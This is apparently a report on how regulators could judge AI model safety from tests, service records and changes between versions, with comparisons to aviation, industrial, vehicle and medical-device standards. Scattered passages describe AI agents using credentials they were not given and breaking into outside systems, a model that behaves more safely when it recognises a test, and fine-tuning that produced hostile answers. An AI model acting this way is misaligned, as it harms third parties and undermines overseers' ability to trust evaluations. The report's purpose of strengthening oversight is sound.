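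Tests are good at finding faults. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test it again before deciding on a release. Trials used this way need not be representative, so evaluators should look for the situations most likely to cause trouble. Outsiders help because they think of different situations. If an evaluator plants a stray password and Model B uses it, the developer has learned something useful, even if such passwords are rare in service.

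Evaluators can also compare versions with relatively few trials. Fifty independent runs of each model would usually be enough to distinguish one that attacks in 29 per cent of runs from one that attacks in 6 per cent. A developer can run the same test after every stage of training to see whether a behaviour is becoming more common. The comparison holds only for the situations tested, as the two Astra simulations show.

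Testing can refute a safety claim in far fewer trials than it takes to support one. Suppose the developer claims that Model B has a serious failure in fewer than one task in a million. Evaluators need 3 million representative trials without a failure to support this. But one serious failure in 1,000 such trials is strong evidence against the claim, because a model as good as the developer claims would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing that early. The failure is still evidence against the claim even if the model identified the trial as a likely test and behaved more safely than usual.

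The authority can use this asymmetry for both of the developer's requests. It can have evaluators it has chosen attack Model B at set points during training and again before release. If they cause a serious failure that the developer cannot explain and correct, the authority can refuse permission. If they cause no such failure, the authority has a reason to move on to the other evidence, and that reason is stronger the more time, access and skill the evaluators had.

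## Approval by service experience

The developer also relies on Model A's record of 1.8 billion conversations without a confirmed serious failure. *Service experience* is the record of a system in real use, offered as evidence of its safety. Unlike testing, it did not require anyone to guess what customers would ask, and Model A could not have achieved a good record merely by recognising tests. But the record includes only events that occurred and that somebody noticed.

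Engineers in other industries often want to reuse equipment that has worked well for years, and their standards specify when a good record counts.

### When standards accept a record

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, accepts service history as an alternative way to meet some of its objectives if the certifier agrees. *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016), a report for the FAA, compares DO-178C's conditions with those of other standards. The applicant must define what counts as an error, measure exposure in suitable units (flight hours for software that runs continuously, demands for software that acts only when called on), and show that the record covers every operating mode and the relevant combinations of inputs.

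IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry, calls such a record *proven in use*. According to a guide by Cristal Standards (2026), a proven-in-use claim does not replace evidence that engineers guarded against design faults. The automation company Omron explains that the applicant must add analysis and testing if the new conditions of use differ in any way from the earlier ones. The 61508 Association's *Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding". At a minimum, the user needs a formal system that collects failure data and separates dangerous failures from safe ones.

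The two standards have four conditions in common.

| Condition | Aviation software (DO-178C) | Industrial systems (IEC 61508) | Question for Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged system | Version control throughout the record, and analysis of every change | No significant design change during the period | Did the developer alter the weights, tools or safeguards in the 180 days? |
| Comparable use | The same or a similar operating environment | Earlier conditions the same or sufficiently close | Will customers keep giving it the same kind of work? |
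| Reliable detection | A dependable method of finding and recording problems | Failures recorded, classified and investigated | Would the developer have learned of a break-in? |
| Enough volume | Depends on the software level and the objective in question | A dangerous failure rate low enough for the safety target | What failure rate can 1.8 billion conversations rule out? |

ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, also allows proven-in-use arguments and sets numerical thresholds for them. For its highest safety class, the manufacturer must show fewer than one relevant incident per billion hours, with 70 per cent confidence. This takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate that in three years, so the condition is realistic for a part that a manufacturer fits to a popular model and does not change.

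Other thresholds are much lower. Mutuel and colleagues report that a European standard for air traffic software accepts a year of service without failure at its second-highest level and six months at the next. A year is 8,760 hours. Under the rule of three, supporting a claimed average time between failures takes three times that long without a failure, so a year rules out only failure rates above about one in 2,900 hours, or one every four months. These periods make sense only as a supplement to evidence about how engineers built the software.

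The same standard does not accept any service experience at its highest level. According to Mutuel and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not accept it at its highest level of criticality either. Suppliers have argued that it should count. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls working for the commission on a case in which a US company and its partner claimed that their software was suitable for new reactors because it had run for decades without failing.

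In practice, service history seldom helps applicants much. Mutuel and colleagues worked out a sequence of questions for judging a service record under the current aviation guidance and found that most paths through the questions lead to discarding the record, often because nobody collected enough detail at the time.

### What a clean record predicts

Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor knows nothing else about it. How likely is it to run for another 1,000? Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the answer with Bayesian statistics, which combine an observer's prior beliefs with the observations. They assumed a constant failure rate and a particular form of complete prior ignorance about it. After a clean period *t*₀, the chance of a further clean period *t* is then

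*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for some period without failing has a one-half chance of running for the same period again without failing. An assessor who wants even odds that a system will last a billion hours must therefore first watch it run for a billion hours without failure, which would take about 114,000 years with one copy.

For Model A, the formula gives a 96 per cent chance of another week without a serious failure at the present traffic, but only a 50 per cent chance of another 180 days. If traffic doubles, the chance for the next 180 days falls to one in three. At 95 per cent confidence, a record of 1.8 billion conversations without a serious failure rules out a rate above one in 600 million, but at 10 million conversations a day, that rate would still produce one serious failure every two months.

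An assessor rarely starts with no knowledge of a system, and better prior evidence improves the forecast. But the forecast then depends mostly on that prior evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the assessor wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but is prepared to test it for only a thousand. The assessor can reach that conclusion only by almost believing it before the test.

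Some complex systems achieve very low failure rates, and their operators learn this by running many copies for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

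Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it lies below a limit. An estimate within 20 per cent of the true rate requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough to show a rate no worse than the human one. The fleet could drive that far in about two months.

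Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use other evidence besides mileage. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, treats it as infeasible to demonstrate safety against rare catastrophes by distance travelled alone. It combines tests, field data and other evidence, and estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

### Building confidence in stages

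An authority can approve a system for a limited initial period of service, then use each period without failures as grounds for approving a larger one, as Rushby and colleagues propose for new aircraft types.

Let *p* again be the assessor's confidence that the software has no relevant fault, and *q* the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The chance of *n* more clean flights after *r* clean ones is then

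[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ].

Nobody knows *q*, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result. This is an intermediate value, at which faulty software had a fair chance of surviving so far but may well fail soon. If *q* were very large, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were tiny, the software would probably survive the next period too. This approach is a form of *conservative Bayesian inference*, which computes the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with what the assessor can justify believing.

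The table shows the results for a long clean record.

| Prior confidence that the software has no such fault | Lowest chance of a clean next period with the same use | With ten times the use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 83 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 97 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 99.7 per cent | 99.3 per cent |

An assessor who is 90 per cent confident beforehand can let the fleet grow tenfold and still expect a failure-free period with at least 93 per cent probability. Without prior confidence, the record guarantees nothing, because the assessor cannot rule out that a bad program has avoided failure by chance. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the more general problem, in which the assessor has beliefs about several ranges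 of failure probability and the record may include failures.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed the staged argument for self-driving cars in 2022. According to the summary in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), the operator deploys in steps and, at each step, recalculates the lowest justifiable probability of operating without failure for a limited future period. Deploying in steps limits the risk early on, while the evidence is still weak.

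The developer of Model A can hardly claim that its model is free of dangerous faults, so the model falls in or near the table's top row. Releasing it in stages would still have limited the damage if it were bad, since a fault that appears in one conversation in a million does less harm among 10,000 users than among 10 million. Under the more favourable assumption of ignorance, the authority could also set each new stage at a tenth of the total conversations so far, which would make the chance of a failure in that stage about 9 per cent. After 1.8 billion conversations, the next stage would be 180 million, or 18 days at the present rate, before the authority reviewed the model again.

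Staging works less well against deliberate misuse, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs access to only one copy and may be among the first 10,000 users. Staging also requires that the developer can stop the rollout, which is impossible once it has published the weights.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, probably have the best-documented service record of any AI system. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) of Waymo analysed 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025. They found that the taxis had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

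The comparison depends on the human benchmark, which the study based on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities and on similar roads, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, the study also raised the human rate to account for unreported crashes. It counted Waymo's crashes regardless of fault, which removes one way for a company to excuse its own system.

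Critics can object that Waymo's employees chose the benchmark, that the adjustment for unreported crashes is an estimate, and that the average human driver is a lenient standard because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Correcting for these problems could change the size of Waymo's advantage, but the errors would have to be very large to eliminate it for serious injuries. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has long argued that the mileage is too short to settle the question for deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so zero deaths over that distance would be unsurprising even for human drivers. Waymo has driven much farther since, but the same calculation applies to the newer totals.

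Waymo's record meets some of the standards' conditions better than others. Serious crashes rarely go unnoticed, the cars' sensors record them, and US rules require the company to report them. The record covers the roads the cars drove on. However, Waymo updated its software as the miles accumulated, so the record combines several versions. Model A's developer has no equivalent of a police report for a conversation that went wrong, and no agreed human benchmark for a general-purpose system.

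### Comparable use and the loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up less than a minute into its first flight. The inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

One part of the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed below this limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran the same software. The faulty calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers had kept it partly because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked on Ariane 4.

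Even a thousand more Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about a speed that Ariane 4 never reached. The conditions that Mutuel and colleagues describe for air traffic software address this kind of mistake. If earlier use kept some abnormal inputs from reaching the software, the applicant must show that the new use will keep them out too, or must test the software on them separately.

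Engineers can compare a rocket's old and new ranges of speed, but Model A's inputs are requests in ordinary language, which have no such scale. The developer can at least divide the record by situation, as *CUBICS* proposes for other machine-learning systems. Suppose only one conversation in 100 let Model A use a tool connected to the internet. The record then contains 18 million conversations in which it could have entered somebody else's computer. If it never did, the record rules out a rate above one in 6 million for these conversations, compared with one in 600 million for all conversations. If the developer now gives every user the tool, the bound of one in 600 million no longer applies. Using the record to support Model B, a different model for different work, requires further assumptions about how much the two models have in common.

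### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

A developer with a large user base can measure common failures precisely. Suppose Model A gives a wrong drug dose in one conversation in 100,000, which produces about 100 cases a day and 18,000 in 180 days. If the developer detects them all, it can estimate the rate to within about 1.5 per cent, and it would notice within a day if an update doubled the rate.

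Heavy use also uncovers faults that testers would almost never meet. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. With a million copies in continuous use, one such fault would cause an error about every two days. The developer's argument is sound on this point, because Model A has met many more odd situations than any laboratory could invent.

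If a catastrophe had a chance of one in 100 billion per conversation, Model A would have about a 98 per cent chance of completing 1.8 billion conversations without it. Over ten years at present traffic, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 31 per cent. The clean record from the first 180 days is nearly as likely for a model with this risk as for one that could never cause the catastrophe, so it hardly helps the authority tell the two apart.

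The size of the loss matters as much as the rate. A system that fails once in ten years and kills one person would compare well with many everyday products. If each failure killed a million people, the same rate would mean an average of 100,000 deaths a year. When harms are small and frequent, a developer can observe some, correct the cause and reduce the total, but with the largest harms, most of the loss may occur in the first failure, before the developer can correct the cause.

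These calculations also wrongly assume that conversations are independent trials. Every copy of Model A has the same weights, so a trick that defeats one copy will probably defeat the others. Somebody may discover such a trick on day 181 and post it on a forum, and thousands of people may use it that evening. The previous 1.8 billion conversations contain little information about how often the trick works, because almost nobody had tried it. An attacker may also have found it months earlier and not yet used it.

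In a 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad examined how doubt about whether trials are independent affects an assessor's confidence. They modelled a safety monitor for a self-driving car and allowed for the possibility that good and bad outcomes come in long runs. As clean trials accumulated, the lowest justifiable confidence in the monitor first rose and then fell, eventually towards zero. As with a perfect test record, the monitor may have spent the whole time in conditions that suited it, and more clean trials do not rule this out.

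An assessor who is almost sure that the trials are independent can rely on the usual calculation for longer. That confidence may be reasonable for a machine in a stable environment, but it is very hard to defend for a public model under attack by people who learn from each other.

### Failures that come to light late

"No confirmed serious failure" may mean that no serious failures occurred or that the developer did not find them. Two cases from 2026 show how long failures can go unnoticed. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the intrusion was not noticed until August. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

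The breaches in the Anthropic case may have been discovered before they were disclosed, so the case does not show exactly how long they went unnoticed. The case also concerns evaluations rather than customers' use, which in one respect makes it more worrying for the authority, because evaluators deliberately study a model's behaviour, while most customers check only whether the job is done.

Delayed detection reduces the usable evidence. If break-ins by Model A take two months to surface, the last 60 days of its record provide little information about them. The developer can then count only the first 120 days, or 1.2 billion conversations, and the bound weakens from one in 600 million to one in 400 million.

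Undetected failures weaken the claim more. The table assumes that the developer has confirmed no failures in 1.8 billion conversations and that it had the same chance of detecting each failure that occurred.

| Share of serious failures the developer would learn of | Highest rate consistent with the record, at 95 per cent confidence | Serious failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | One in 600 million | One every 60 days |
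| One in 10 | One in 60 million | One every 6 days |
| One in 100 | One in 6 million | Nearly 2 a day |
| One in 1,000 | One in 600,000 | About 17 a day |

The developer does not know which row applies and cannot learn this from a longer clean record, because a company that stopped looking for problems would have a perfect record.

Records can also mislead when they include every failure but too little detail. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study considers a monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and compares an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only the total. Both need the same number of clean trials as long as there are no failures. If the monitor fails once after the assessors have reached 95 per cent confidence in it, they need different numbers of further clean trials to restore that confidence.

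After about 900 billion clean trials and one failure, the assessor who knew the type of failure needed about 10 trillion more clean trials to regain the lost confidence. The assessor who knew only the total number of failures needed about a thousandth as many. Under weaker prior assumptions, the first assessor could never regain that confidence, because a good monitor might be practically incapable of that type of failure, so a single instance was strong evidence of a bad monitor. The second assessor's result was dangerously optimistic, despite an attempt to be cautious.

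The study does not model unnoticed failures and leaves incomplete observation for later work. Its result still applies to Model A's incident log. The entry "unauthorised access, resolved" might describe a mistyped address or the deliberate use of stolen credentials, and the authority would draw very different conclusions from each.

### Improving the record

The developer can reply that it need not wait for confirmed harm. A *near miss* is an event that could have become a serious failure but did not, such as when Model A tries a password it has no permission to use and the server rejects it. Near misses happen more often than failures, so the developer can measure them sooner.

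Near misses can also cast doubt on a clean record. Suppose the developer finds 500 such break-in attempts among the 1.8 billion conversations, and servers normally reject 99 in 100. About five attempts should have succeeded, and the chance that none did is less than 1 per cent. The developer has therefore probably overlooked some break-ins, unless these servers were unusually well protected. This reasoning requires a sound estimate of how often near misses turn into failures, which nobody has for new kinds of harm.

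Near misses can be difficult to judge. If a filter stops Model A halfway through a task, nobody sees what the model would have done next. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with cars. When a monitor brakes and no crash follows, braking may or may not have been necessary. To find out, researchers replay the situation in simulation, using data logged before the intervention. The developer could restart Model A in an isolated copy of the task if it has kept the model version, the full input and the state of the tools. The result would still depend on how closely the copy matches the original task.

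Transcript review finds failures that users did not report, but a random sample is too small to rule out rare ones. If a system has 10 million conversations a day and people read 300,000 transcripts without finding a serious failure, there could still be 100 a day. Another model can screen every conversation, but if it wrongly flags one in 1,000, people have to check 10,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for about 100 reviewers.

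The developer can measure how well the screening works by planting known failures among the transcripts. If reviewers find 90 of 100, the authority has a reason to choose a row near the top of the table, at least for the kinds of failure the developer thought to plant. Some harm leaves no trace in a transcript, as when a user follows wrong medical advice and falls ill weeks later. Some customers may also not allow the developer to keep their conversations.

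Incident reports can fill part of this gap, but the people who suffer a break-in may never have used Model A. The supplier whose server the model entered sees an unfamiliar login and has no reason to call an AI company. A reporting channel therefore has to be open to outsiders, and agents need to identify themselves in a way victims can trace. The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice do not solve the problem, because they start only when the company learns that its model was involved.

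Aviation guidance requires applicants to describe how they detected problems in service and how reliable that method was. For each kind of serious failure, the authority could similarly ask Model A's developer who would have noticed it, how long detection would have taken, and what share of planted cases the detection method found. If the developer cannot answer, the authority should give the clean record no weight for that kind of failure, however many conversations the record contains.

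## Evidence for a changed system

Suppose the authority examines Model A's record and accepts that there were no serious failures and that the developer would have noticed any. The developer, however, is asking to train and release Model B. Some of the evidence about Model A may still hold for Model B, depending on how the two models differ.

The problem also arises within a single product, because the developer may have altered Model A several times in its 180 days while selling it under the same name.

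### What can change

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with conventional engineering. Once engineers have validated a conventional system against fixed requirements, the argument for its safety largely holds until the design changes. An AI system's risks can shift whenever someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples), connects it to other software or uses it in a new setting.

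The table lists the main changes and their usual effect on earlier evidence.

| Change | Earlier evidence it undermines | Evidence that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| New weights from a new training run | Tests and service records of the old model's behaviour | Audits of the developer's practices; checks on isolation software that stays the same |
| Fine-tuning | Refusal rates and other measured behaviour, even on unrelated subjects | Findings that the model lacks a capability, if the training could not have taught it |
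| New tools | Findings that the system cannot cause a given harm; records of use without the tool | Tests of the model's answers when it has no tools |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) | Measured rates of refusal and error | Capability findings, if evaluators tried many prompts |
| More inference compute (computing power spent on each request) | Findings that the model is too weak | Tests run with at least as much compute |
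| Different safeguards | Tests and records that depended on the old safeguards | Tests run with all safeguards off |
| Different users or uses | Failure rates estimated for the old mix of requests | Failure rates in particular situations, weighted by their new frequency |

A small change to a model's weights can have wide effects. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the code contained security holes. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. An assessor who retested only the model's programming would have missed this change.

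The company that relies on the evidence may not control the change. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications run on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice. If a recruitment firm builds its applicant-ranking tool on Model B, Model B's developer could change the tool's behaviour by updating the model, and the firm's test results would then describe only the earlier version.

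### How regulators treat changed products

#### Aviation's changed product rule

An aircraft maker needs a *type certificate*, the regulator's approval of a design. A maker that later changes the design can usually apply to amend the certificate. It needs a new one only if the FAA finds the change so extensive that it requires a substantially complete investigation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

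For other changes, the maker must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the safety requirements in force on the day it applies for approval. eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* allows older requirements if the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the part in question, or if the latest requirements would be impractical or add little safety. A change automatically counts as significant if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certificate no longer hold.

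The FAA introduced this rule in 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more modified versions of approved ones (FAA, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*). Small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product (FAA, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, 2013). The agency therefore judges each change together with all relevant earlier ones. The original wording required the applicant to show that the "changed product" complied. In 2012 the FAA limited this requirement to the change and the areas it affects, because the rule was meant to evaluate the change without certifying the whole aircraft again (FAA, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, 2012).

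The rule saves work because engineers can usually tell which parts of an aircraft a change affects. A new cabin floor, for example, does not alter the fuel pumps. Nobody can yet isolate the effects of a change to part of a neural network, because further training can adjust every weight. If the authority applied the rule to Model B, it would have to treat the whole model as an affected area. It could still treat the isolation software as unaffected if the developer had not changed it and Model B were no better at escaping from it than Model A.

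#### Medical devices

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) process, a maker can bring many types of medical device to market by showing that the new device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

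The predicate may itself have reached the market through a comparison with an older device. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one such chain through 95 devices over more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip implant in 2010 after an unusually large share of patients needed another operation. Each comparison may have been reasonable, but many small differences can add up to a device that hardly resembles the first.

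Software makers often know that they will update their products. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. For an AI device, the maker describes the changes it intends, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker may then make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one. A later applicant may use only the version that existed before any changes under the plan as a predicate (the device to which it claims equivalence), which limits drift.

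Such a plan works well for a program that finds tumours in scans. The maker can promise to retrain it on images from additional scanners and to release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. The developer of Model B can also specify the model's next training tasks and tests, but cannot list the abilities the training will produce.

#### Substantial modification under the AI Act

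Article 3(23) of the EU's AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for a high-risk system modified in this way. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications.

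The Act therefore accepts planned changes much as the US device law does. However, most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, so the same company would plan the change, approve the plan and decide whether a later change fell outside it. These provisions would apply to the recruitment firm's tool, but not to Model B itself.

#### Reference models under the Code of Practice

The European Commission's Code of Practice, which does apply to models like Model B, lets a developer compare a new model with a *safe reference model*. The comparison is made separately for each systemic risk, such as cyber-attacks. A model can serve as the reference for a risk if it meets three conditions:

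- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, the developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The developer knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
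- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it meets three more:

- After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On up-to-date but lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, both for general capabilities and for those relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
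- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that the risk has risen.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model.

A developer whose model qualifies does not have to arrange outside evaluations before release or give independent evaluators free access afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report or, if all its models qualify, of its safety framework. It may skip the six-monthly update of the report if the model qualifies for every risk identified. It still has to send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

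These conditions suit a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model. If Model A could not break into a company network even with every tool and skilled help, and the new version is weaker in every relevant respect, there is good reason to think the new version cannot either. Model B fails the second condition because its developer trained it to be more capable than Model A.

The first condition for a reference model is generous, because a model released before July 2025 may qualify without having completed the Code's risk assessment, provided only that nothing else suggests unacceptable risk. The Code also does not clearly prevent a developer from using each new version as the reference for the next. If ten successive versions each scored 3 per cent higher than the one before, and the developer dismissed each increase as minor, the last would score 34 per cent higher than the original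 reference model.

If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to carry out the duties it had skipped. Suppose Model A served as the reference for a smaller version, and investigators then discovered that Model A had been breaking into servers. The smaller version could stay on sale for six months without the outside evaluation it had skipped. However, the developer would have to update its risk assessment sooner, because the Code treats a serious incident involving a similar model as a reason to do so.

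The Code is stricter about changes to a model already on sale. It lists further training, additional tools and increased inference compute as changes that may undermine the original justification. If the developer deliberately makes such a change and it materially undermines the justification, the developer must complete a new full assessment before releasing the changed version.

Developers have used similar comparisons in their own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, since rewritten, required a comprehensive assessment if a new model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. The thresholds were a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Below both thresholds, Anthropic could rely on its earlier finding that a model lacked dangerous capabilities. This is narrower than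 the Model B developer's proposal to rely on a predecessor's good behaviour in service.

The four legal approaches differ most in how they deal with many small changes.

| Approach | What the changed product is compared with | What needs fresh evidence | Protection against gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed product rule | The certified design | The change and the areas it affects | The regulator considers all relevant earlier changes together |
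| Substantial equivalence | A device already on sale | The differences from that device | Little in the basic process; versions altered under a change control plan cannot serve as predicates |
| Substantial modification | The system as first assessed, with its planned changes | The whole system, once a modification is substantial | None stated in the definition |
| Similarly safe or safer model | A safe reference model | Risk identification, light benchmarks and known differences | A safety margin, but no explicit limit on chains |

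### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation had the strongest written protection against drift, but it failed for the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 by amending the certificate of the previous 737 generation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that some of the requirements the aircraft had to meet dated from the original certification in 1967.

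The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which affected how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the earlier aircraft, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to slow flight with the nose high. Dominic Gates of *The Seattle Times* reported in *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019) that the initial safety analysis gave a limit of 0.6 degrees for each movement of the stabiliser. The version that entered service could move it 2.5 degrees at a time and repeat the movement. The FAA (2022) later listed this repetition among the safety issues, along with the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser and its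 dependence on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected MCAS had forced each plane's nose down because one faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

JATR found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The process dealt well with individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, how systems worked together or how pilots would respond. The process did not require a new assessment of areas that a change did not affect, or an analysis of every interaction at the level of the whole aircraft. In a covering letter, the team's chairman asked whether poor communication was part of the reason Boeing and the FAA overlooked the consequences when MCAS changed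 from a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one.

People also treated the pilots as an unchanged part of the system. Safety assessments relied on assumptions about how quickly a crew would recognise a fault and respond, and JATR found that the guidance on these times needed updating. The letter also questioned whether certification took enough account of startled crews facing several alarms at once. Team members recommended that the FAA assess every change as part of the whole aircraft system, including its flight and maintenance crews. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety requirements and needs a new certificate.

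The rule was only part of the problem. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel also found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and had "limited involvement" in overseeing it, and that Boeing staff who did certification work had come under undue pressure. A better rule might not have helped a regulator that did not know how the system worked. The accidents do not prove that regulators should never carry evidence over. JATR's letter gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and many of those flights were in modified versions of older designs.

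The same sequence of events could happen with Model B. Suppose evaluators test an early version that can only read a customer's files, and the developer later lets it change them. Reusing the first assessment because the model "already had file access" would repeat the mistake made with MCAS. Human oversight may change too. Model A's users watched it work and could stop it, but nobody will watch most of what Model B does.

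### How much of an old record carries over

Many industries accept some version of the argument that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. French railway law, for example, requires that a change leave safety "globally at least equivalent". *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) groups this idea with "proven in use" and other arguments that certifiers encounter. Statisticians have worked out how much confidence such a claim justifies.

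#### Replacing one system with another

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system A and a new system B that do the same job in the same environment. Their example is the software that shuts down a reactor. Let *p* be the probability that A fails when called on, and let *c* be the assessor's confidence that B is no more likely to fail than A.

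Suppose the assessor knows *p* exactly. With probability *c*, B fails no more often than A, and in the worst case equally often. With probability 1 − *c*, B is worse, and nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs limits how much worse. The expected failure probability of B is therefore at most

*cp* + (1 − *c*).

If *p* is one in 1,000 and *c* is 90 per cent, this comes to about one in ten. The doubt contributes 100 times as much as the old system's known failures, so even an excellent record for A would hardly improve the result.

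Testing B reduces that doubt quickly, because a very bad system would soon fail. The next table is for an assessor who is 99 per cent sure that A fails no more than once in 1,000 demands and 90 per cent sure that B is no worse than A. In the last column, the assessor also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A can never fail.

| Failure-free tests of B | Worst-case expected failure probability of B | The same, with a 50 per cent chance that A is perfect |
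|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 213 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

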